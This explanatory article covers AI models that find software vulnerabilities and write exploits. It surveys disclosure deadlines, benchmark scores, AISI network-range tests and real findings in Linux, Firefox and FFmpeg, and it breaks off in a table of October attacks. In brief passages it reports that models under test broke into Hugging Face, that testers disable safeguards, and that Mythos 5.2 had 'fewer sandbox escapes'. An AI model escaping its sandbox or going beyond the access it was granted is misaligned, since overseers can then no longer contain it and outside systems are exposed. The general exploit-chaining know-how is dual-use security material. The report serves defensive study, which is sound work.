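# AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and whether AI developers should do defensive security work with them

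## What is a software vulnerability, and why are AI models tested for finding them?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets someone do what the program's owners did not intend, such as reading a stranger's medical record or taking control of a phone. Every large program has some. Finding the serious ones used to take skills that few people had, so many went unnoticed for years. General-purpose AI models can now find them too. Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that one of the company's unreleased models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

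Companies that build such models test them for this ability before release, and some also use them to look for flaws in other people's software so that the owners can fix them. Whether companies should do this defensive work became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

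### A mistake in a photo library

Suppose a volunteer writes a small piece of free software that opens photographs, and hundreds of phone apps build it in. Each photo can have a caption. The volunteer sets aside memory for 200 characters but forgets to make the program check that the caption fits. This does no harm for eleven years because nobody writes a caption longer than that. Then someone opens a photo with a 5,000-character caption. The program writes the extra characters over whatever is next in memory, and the app crashes.

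The missing check is the vulnerability. It can be more than a nuisance because the neighbouring memory may hold data that controls what the program does. Someone who chooses the surplus data carefully may be able to make the app run their own instructions. A photo file that reliably does this is an exploit, which is a working way of using the vulnerability.

The missing check is a zero-day as long as it is unknown to the volunteer, who has therefore had zero days to prepare a fix. Once the volunteer publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day. Anyone can then read about it, and it remains on every phone whose owner has not updated.

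An attacker often needs more than one flaw. Modern operating systems place their code and data at random locations in memory, so someone who can write to memory still does not know what they are overwriting. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers usually get around this defence in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. They use a different vulnerability, one that lets them read memory, to find the locations, and can then make use of the flaw that lets them write. Phones also isolate each app from the rest of the device, so the attacker with the photo would need yet another flaw to get beyond the app. A series of vulnerabilities used one after another in this way is called an exploit chain.

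### From discovery to the user's phone

Suppose a security researcher finds the missing check before any attacker does. At first the researcher has only a crash, or a suspicion from reading the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the glossary to a public tally of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, calls findings at this stage "candidates".

The next step is triage, in which someone has to reproduce the crash, trace it to the caption code, check whether anyone has already reported it, and judge how much damage it could do. Six outside security firms do much of this work for Anthropic. By November 2, 2026, the company's models had produced 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real, a count that includes flaws somebody else had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix.

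The researcher then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. A good report also helps the maintainer fix the flaw. When a Claude model found its first flaw in the Firefox browser, an Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine and two colleagues checked it again. They then reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, with a description and a proposed patch.

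The fix for the photo library is one added line that rejects captions over 200 characters. The volunteer releases it, and the flaw usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures so people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing a notice.

None of this has yet protected anybody's phone, because hundreds of apps still contain the old library. Each app's developer has to add the new version and release an update. Willis (2025) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, points out that the flaw is fixed for users only when they download and install that update.

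Attackers can exploit a vulnerability at almost every stage. An attacker who finds the missing check before the researcher does can use it for as long as it stays secret. Finding it between the report and the fix is nearly as useful, because users still have no defence even though the maintainer knows of the problem. Security researchers call this second, independent finding "rediscovery", and the case for fixing a vulnerability quickly depends heavily on how often it happens.

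Releasing a fix also gives attackers an opportunity, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Anyone who can read it may build an exploit and use it against people who have not updated. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Users used to have some protection during this gap because working backwards from a patch took skill and patience. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, now recommends assuming that no time passes between patch and attack, and calls that assumption imperfect but reasonable.

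Figures from real break-ins suggest that defenders were already failing to keep up with attackers before AI had much to do with it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of cases, more than through any other method. Mandiant estimated the mean time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released. A few flaws exploited months before a patch could lower that mean considerably, so it does not show that most exploitation happens before a patch. Kutscher also declines to call 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

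### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the software's maintainers about a vulnerability first and publishing details only after a fix or an agreed delay. In an older form of the custom, the software's maker decided how long the delay lasted. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Project Zero (2019). Google's Project Zero team therefore set a limit of 90 days, after which it would publish details whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025, it had applied the limit to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a fix.

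One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps criminals. Project Zero replied that an attack usually needs several flaws used together, that turning a flaw into a dependable attack takes a lot more work, and that anyone able to do that work could find flaws themselves. This was a good argument when the work was slow, but it is weaker now. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

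But the same change also strengthens the case for short deadlines. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days helps only if nobody else finds it in that time, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that more flaws are being found independently by others as models improve. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their limits in November 2026. From February 2027, Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028, 30 days after. For reports made from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Both set a limit of seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. Google is phasing in its change because software makers warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their repair processes, and that those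 who could not meet the new limit might stop trying.

The two policies differ on when to publish technical details after a fix is released. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* calls for a wait, generally 30 days, before the company publishes full details, so that users have time to install the patch. Google used to allow a similar wait but no longer does. Silvanovich argues that attackers can learn the details from the patch almost at once, so waiting only creates a false sense of secrecy. If so, Anthropic's wait protects users only against attackers who can't or don't use a capable model to analyze the patch. That group is probably shrinking, but it may not be small yet.

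### How people searched before

In manual review, the oldest method, a specialist reads the code and looks for what its author took for granted. A good reviewer might well spot the missing caption check, but large programs run to millions of lines and good reviewers are scarce. Automated scanners read code without running it and compare it with patterns of familiar mistakes. They are quick, but they flag a lot of harmless code and miss mistakes that fit no pattern.

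Fuzzing finds bugs by brute force. A tool called a fuzzer feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. If it generated enough photo files, one would very likely have an overlong caption. When fuzzers first came into wide use, some people feared that they would mostly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now standard tools for defenders, and a project named OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software.

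Fuzzing still misses some flaws. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. The line failed only under conditions that real video never produces, and random input may never produce them either.

Whether a fuzzer can catch a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. The caption flaw is a memory error, meaning that the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Such errors are common in software written in C and C++, older languages that leave memory management to the programmer and that operating systems and browsers are still built on. Memory errors are easy to confirm because they tend to crash the program, and a checking tool can stop it the moment it touches the wrong memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an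 earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real.

A logic error is a mistake in what a program is written to do. For example, the photo app's server might check that a visitor to an online album has logged in but not that the album is theirs, so any customer can look through any other customer's pictures. Nothing crashes, and one has to know what the program is for to recognise the error, so fuzzers miss most logic errors. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can tell intended behaviour from actual behaviour and has found ways past login pages, but that their near-perfect method of checking the model's claims does not work for logic errors. They concentrated on memory errors partly because those are easy to verify, so a published list of AI findings is not a fair sample of the flaws that models can find.

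### Why developers test for this ability

Unlike a company that sells a fuzzer, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what its product can do. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. Training a model to program better may also make it better at breaking into software, and the developer can find out how much better only by testing it.

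Testing a model before release leaves time to act on the results. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes the tests as a source of early warning, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results can change what a company does with a model, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into complete attacks, more than its ability to find flaws.

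The classic test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The organisers build a practice target with a weakness in it and hide a short piece of text inside. Anyone who produces the text has broken in, so scoring is simple. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that, in less than a year, Claude models had gone from solving under a quarter of one set of exercises written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. Testers have since moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into, and to real software. Real software can contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found before, and a model that finds one cannot have memorised the answer.

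In these tests the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results by itself. Testers therefore place it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Sandboxes vary greatly in how isolated they are. Carlini and colleagues cut theirs off from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes virtual machines that separated the agents from the institute's other systems but let them use the open internet, because a human attacker would have it too.

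Testers also commonly switch off the cyber safeguards, the filters and refusals that stop a released model from helping with attacks. If safeguards make a model refuse to attack a target, the test doesn't show whether the model could have done it. Safeguards can fail, and a developer deciding how strong to make them needs to know the most the model could do without them. AISI gives this as its reason, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the practice as standard. However, removing the safeguards from a model that has been told to attack something also removes a barrier between it and the outside world, so containing it depends more on the sandbox.

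Security specialists call this kind of ability dual-use because it can be used for both attack and defence. A model that can find the missing caption check can help the volunteer fix the flaw or help a thief exploit it. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

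## How does a general-purpose model find a flaw and turn it into an attack?

Anthropic has published an outline of how its models search for vulnerabilities, and the process resembles a human reviewer's. The model gets the program's source code, a copy of the program that it can run, and ordinary programming tools such as a debugger, which pauses a program so that the model can inspect its inner state. The model then works as an agent, deciding for itself what to try next.

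Suppose an agent is searching the photo library with the missing caption check. It reads the code and sees that the program sets aside memory for 200 characters. It looks for the line that rejects longer captions and can't find one. The flaw is still only a guess, because the check may be somewhere else. So the agent makes a photo with a long caption and opens it. A crash is good evidence that the guess was right. If the program rejects the photo, other code must be checking the length, and the agent goes back to reading. Finally, it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it. Carlini and colleagues describe this cycle for Mythos Preview, and say that almost all the flaws they identified were found this way, without human help after the initial request.

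The agent also has to check its own tests. In an earlier project that Anthropic published, an agent worked out a rule that a piece of software should always obey and wrote a test for it, which the software passed. The agent then noticed that the test ignored any error. When it corrected this, the test failed and exposed a real bug. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were noticeably better than Sonnet 4 at correcting themselves in this way. A model can evidently show that something is broken without understanding why. In another run, the agent found a real bug in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, but its proposed fix was wrong, and people had to trace the true cause.

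A second agent then checks the report, mainly to set aside flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody. People then review it. In 198 reports on flaws Mythos Preview found, outside experts gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the model's ratings of lesser flaws may be less accurate.

Most attempts find nothing important. About a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The attempt that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would find it. Human experts have limited attention, so they skip code they assume someone has already checked. Carlini and colleagues think much of the models' advantage comes from not having to skip that code.

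The same cycle works on software whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview can take a compiled program, reconstruct plausible source code for it, and search that code for flaws, checking its guesses against the original program.

### Why skill at programming carries over

Much of the skill needed to find vulnerabilities is part of ordinary programming, so a model can learn it without special training. Programmers adding a feature to a large program have to work out what the existing code assumes, what values might reach it, and what will happen if one is unexpected. When debugging, they have to reason backwards from a wrong result to the line that caused it. A model that can already do this mainly needs to apply the same reasoning to what a hostile user might do.

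In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported testing how far this general skill goes by giving Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary tools, with no special instructions and no software built to guide the search. Three of the flaws it found, which the maintainers have since fixed, show different kinds of reasoning.

The model looked for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript documents, first by fuzzing it and then by reading the code, but found none. It then looked through the record of past changes and found one that had fixed a security problem. Programmers often make the same mistake in more than one place, and the model found similar code that the earlier fix had not covered. It confirmed the flaw by producing a document that crashed the program.

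In OpenSC, which handles data from smart cards, the model looked for operations that experienced C programmers distrust because they join pieces of text without checking that the result fits. It found several in a row where the combined text could overflow the memory set aside for it. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because an input has to meet many conditions to get there, but the model could flag it from reading the source.

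Finding the flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, took some understanding of a compression algorithm. The library's code assumed that compressed image data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but GIF's compression method can in unusual cases make the data larger, and the data then overflows the memory set aside for it. The model recognised this and built an image that demonstrated the overflow. A fuzzer could run every line of the library and still miss this flaw, because the overflow depends on a very particular sequence of operations.

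### What fuzzers miss

The FFmpeg flaw shows the same weakness in fuzzing, because automated tests ran the faulty line five million times without detecting it. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a record of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. One number in that record means "no slice here", but FFmpeg could also assign that number to a real slice. If it did, the program would treat an empty position as part of the picture and write outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

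Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the slice numbers never get near the special one. Anthropic's figure of five million runs is therefore weak evidence that the line was well tested, since nearly all of those runs would have executed it under harmless conditions. Someone reading the code who notices both the special number and the missing limit can see the conflict without running the program.

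Fuzzers still find many bugs that models miss. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. One is a fuzzer designed for such software, and the other is Big Sleep, an AI agent that reviews new code every day. From April to September 2026, the fuzzer filed 178 vulnerability reports and Big Sleep filed 95. Many of those reports were duplicates or needed no action. Of the reports that led to a fix, 45 came from Big Sleep and 37 from the fuzzer. The two systems overlapped on about 25% of the specific bugs. Groß thinks that figure is probably too low, and separate experiments put the overlap at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, dropping either method would leave many vulnerabilities unfound. Groß could not say which system is cheaper per bug, because nobody has tuned either one for cost.

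### Knowing when a guess is right

A crash can confirm that a flaw is real without a person having to check, so an agent can make hundreds of wrong guesses and discard them, using only computing time. Carlini and colleagues had not encountered any false alarms in their FFmpeg work when they published. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the hidden text serves the same purpose, because the agent has either found it or not. A crash does not show that the flaw matters, so a second check is needed even when every crash is genuine.

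Logic errors give no such signal. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules that belong to one program, such as letting each voter vote only once. A tool can check the first kind in any program, but checking the second kind requires knowing the rule, which often nobody has written down. An agent that gets the photo server to show it a stranger's album hasn't shown that there is a flaw unless it also knows that the album should have been private.

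Specialists call a signal of this kind an oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on December 2, compares four ways of using a model to find logic errors without one:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its guesses, much as in the cycle described above.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code always obeys a rule, and looks for a flaw wherever the argument breaks down.
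- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks that detect a broken rule, and a fuzzer supplies the inputs.
- In symbolic execution, a program called an engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would break the rule. The model directs it.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers took 21 logic errors, disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in four open-source projects, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before each fix. In "blind" trials the model had to work out which rule the code should obey, while in "informed" trials the researchers told it the rule. Each method had three attempts at each error, and one success was enough.

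| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods probably did best because the hard part is knowing what rule the code should follow. The researchers attribute the result to models being good at inferring what code is meant to do and testing their guesses about it. Fuzzers and symbolic engines instead help find an input that breaks a rule someone has already stated precisely. The results fit this explanation. Telling the model the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs, but hardly helped the fuzzer, which still had to hit the right conditions with random inputs. In symbolic execution, the model found most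 of the flaws by reading the code, and the engine added little.

The test was small, and 17 of the 21 errors came from two projects, the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The researchers counted a success when an input produced different results before and after the fix, but an unknown flaw has no fix to compare with. The scores show that models can locate logic errors, but not how reliably a model or anyone else can confirm a new one.

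*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the models found 316 further bugs in the old versions of the software they searched. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, so the models were not just inventing problems. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers. A separate search of current software found a logic error in macOS that would have let any local user take full control of the computer. Apple has fixed it. Newer hardware protections for memory would not have stopped an attack, because the flaw was not a memory error.

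### How much depends on the model

The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 errors, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models have memorized some of the old errors from their training data, which probably explains part of the rise.

A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, thinks the most advanced models get too much credit and that much of the ability lies in the workflow around a model. The researcher reports using commercially available models to repeat discoveries that Anthropic had presented as the work of Mythos Preview. Repeating a published discovery is easier than making it, because one already knows there is something to look for. A good workflow may well let a weaker model find more than it otherwise would, but it's hard to explain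 by workflow why Anthropic's nine models, which all used the same method, had scores ranging from one to 15.

Models can also improve the tools they work with. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no analysis tools. The firm's agents spent six months building some, and these tools found real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker steal account holders' money. Simple methods worked best in the logic-error test, but that test gave models code in well-known languages, which they could already read fluently.

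### From a flaw to an attack

A model that has found a flaw and an input that triggers it must still write an exploit to attack the software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate capabilities, and points out that an attacker needs both.

Writing the exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw. Almost any overlong caption will crash the photo app, which is enough to reveal the flaw. To take the app over, an attacker has to get exactly the right values into exactly the right place, despite the operating system's defences, and a small error generally just causes another crash.

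A model's skill at finding flaws can differ greatly from its skill at exploiting them. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in the browser than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Mythos Preview, announced a month later, greatly narrowed the gap but did not close it. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn the flaw it found in FFmpeg into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to exploit it.

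It found many memory errors in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and an attacker could have triggered many of these from another computer. But in several thousand attempts it produced no exploit that worked remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that gave complete control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. By October, an unreleased research model had helped to develop a remote attack on Linux that needed no action from the user, according to Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026).

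Attacks on well-defended systems usually depend on chaining several flaws together. A single flaw tends to give the attacker one forbidden ability, called an exploit primitive, such as reading or changing a piece of memory. Combining these primitives is the skill that most worried Cheng and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues give nearly a dozen examples in the Linux kernel, each using two to four vulnerabilities.

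Chaining flaws together makes minor ones important, so a maintainer who rates each report separately could underrate a flaw that only reveals where something is stored. Chaining also takes planning, since each stage has to leave the attacker in a position to begin the next. Attacks on browsers need especially long chains because browsers isolate a web page's code from the rest of the computer. In one case, Mythos Preview found and combined the first flaws on its own, and the researchers then worked with it to extend the attack. When someone visited the resulting web page, the attacker could change the core of the operating system.

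Some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken, because a model can do tedious work quickly, but they expect defences that impose a hard barrier to remain useful. They count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier. Mythos Preview got past it in some of their examples, but it had to find another vulnerability to do so.

Defenders also have reason to write exploits, because trying to exploit a flaw is one of the best ways to learn how serious it is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old memory error in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw harmless from reading the code, because a standard defence normally blocks attacks of that type. The model's working exploit showed that the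 defence did not cover that part of the program.

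## How well do models do, on tests and in real software?

The evidence comes from tests whose organisers know the answers and from searches of software in everyday use. Tests give every model the same problems, so they are good for comparing models and tracking progress. But the answers may have been in a model's training data, and a test stops distinguishing between the best models once they all solve nearly everything. Searches of real software avoid the memorisation problem, but nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so the results don't show what fraction a model found.

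### Scores on public tests

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag exercises from four competitions. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, solved about a fifth of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved every one on the first attempt, so Cybench can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

CyberGym is closer to a security researcher's daily work. It contains 1,507 known flaws in real programs. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program but not the repaired version. An input that crashes both would suggest that the model had hit some other flaw. The best scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 74%.

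A score of 85% may be close to the maximum possible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that the maximum is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. When any crash counts as a success, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench to measure how far a model can get beyond causing a crash, which is only the start of an attack. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and has to write an exploit while V8's own defences are switched on. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes throughout V8, which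 in a browser would mean controlling a whole tab.

Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41. Only one other model on the public leaderboard reached that level, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary software. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself but gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Lee also studied some of the exploits closely. For one flaw, the known public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

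Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can take, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The version that Cheng and colleagues used in May has 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited. All of the cases were reported after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about them in training. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took the equivalent of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

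Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks people who had argued that the two models were equally good were misled by tests on which both scored close to the maximum, and by results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

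Most of those fifteen tests measure how well a model writes exploits. In June, Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. The trend in its index therefore shows much less about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Anthropic's logic-error test from December fills a small part of that gap. Anthropic also reported better results at finding vulnerabilities when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

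### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no model to sell, so its results are a useful check on what developers report about their own models. It has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded on those 73% of the time.

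Even an expert-level exercise tests only one or two skills. Someone attacking a company has to break into one computer, look around, steal a password, move to the next computer, and keep going for dozens of steps. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure this. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

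Those averages probably understate what the models could achieve on a larger budget. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit.

In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic released to its partners later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every attempt.

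Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. Nobody was watching for intruders, there were no defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it access. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against good defences, and plans to add active defenders to future tests. The finding still matters because many real networks are small and weakly defended.

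### Two working exploits, then 181

Anthropic chose Firefox as a target because Mozilla and others test it heavily. Over two weeks in early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it, the first after 20 minutes. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Ben Asher and colleagues then gave the model the flaws it had found and told it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits.

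A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, the model got only as far as controlling some of the values the processor was using. The 181 exploits are counted by successful attempt, so many of them may use the same few flaws.

Both models worked under the same conditions, which were much easier than in a real attack. The target was a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code. It lacked some of the real browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines such code. The models also didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the exploits would not work on an updated browser. Ben Asher and colleagues call the two Opus 4.6 exploits crude and say that Firefox's full defences would have stopped them. The experiment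 is good evidence that Mythos Preview is far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, but it is weak evidence of how easily either model could take over somebody's computer.

Two other tests by Carlini and colleagues used more realistic targets. In one, the models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash in each case from one to five, where five means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three at best, and only once. Mythos Preview reached level five in ten fully patched programs.

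In the other, Mythos Preview received a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. In a few cases, it referred to published exploits. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the result, because the exploits the model wrote for previously unknown flaws were just as sophisticated.

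Users also needed little security expertise. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit by the next morning.

### Early finds in real software

Google introduced its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, in 2024. That year, the agent found a memory error in the database SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. In April 2025, according to SC Media, Microsoft announced that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer's operating system. A month later, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown memory error in the part of Linux that shares files over a network.

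The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Each team entered an automated system that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. They found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones.

The numbers were much larger by February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 zero-days during testing. All were in open-source software, much of it built by small teams of volunteers. The researchers focused on memory errors, and the model removed duplicates and ranked its findings before any person saw them. VentureBeat reported that as the count kept rising, Anthropic brought in outside security professionals to check the flaws and write patches.

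Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the Linux kernel one file at a time. It found a 23-year-old flaw that let an attacker read sensitive memory over the network. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* explains that Carlini likes to present this example because finding the flaw required a detailed understanding of how Linux computers share files, and looking for familiar patterns wouldn't have been enough.

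### April to June 2026

The oldest flaw that Anthropic described when it announced Mythos Preview in April had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it repeatedly. OpenBSD often runs firewalls and routers, so a crash could cut off a whole network. The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was more serious because it gave a stranger complete control of the machine.

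Some of the logic errors that Carlini and colleagues reported let strangers make themselves administrators of a web application. Some of the flaws they reported in widely used cryptography libraries would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, or read encrypted messages. These library flaws were mistakes in the software, not weaknesses in the underlying mathematics like those that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December.

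Companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing mostly praised it. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that also used OpenAI's models, said such models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The programme gave these companies early access, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.

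Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations publicly recorded 142% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme called Daybreak. Companies that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the last one. The rise shows that the models were finding many flaws, but not how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview in particular.

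The US government also tested the model on its own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that the tests had found vulnerabilities in classified systems and that the government had confirmed this. The result is interesting because the software is secret, so the model is unlikely to have seen it in training. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check how many flaws there were or how serious they were.

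### Five attacks in October

On October 27, Anthropic described five attacks that an unreleased research model developed against some of the most widely used software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each attack does and depends on.

| Target | What the attack does | What it needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs the attacker's code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user opens a malicious web page | October 20 |
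| Safari | Lets a website read the user's data on other sites, such as email or a bank account | The user opens a malicious web page | June 29 |
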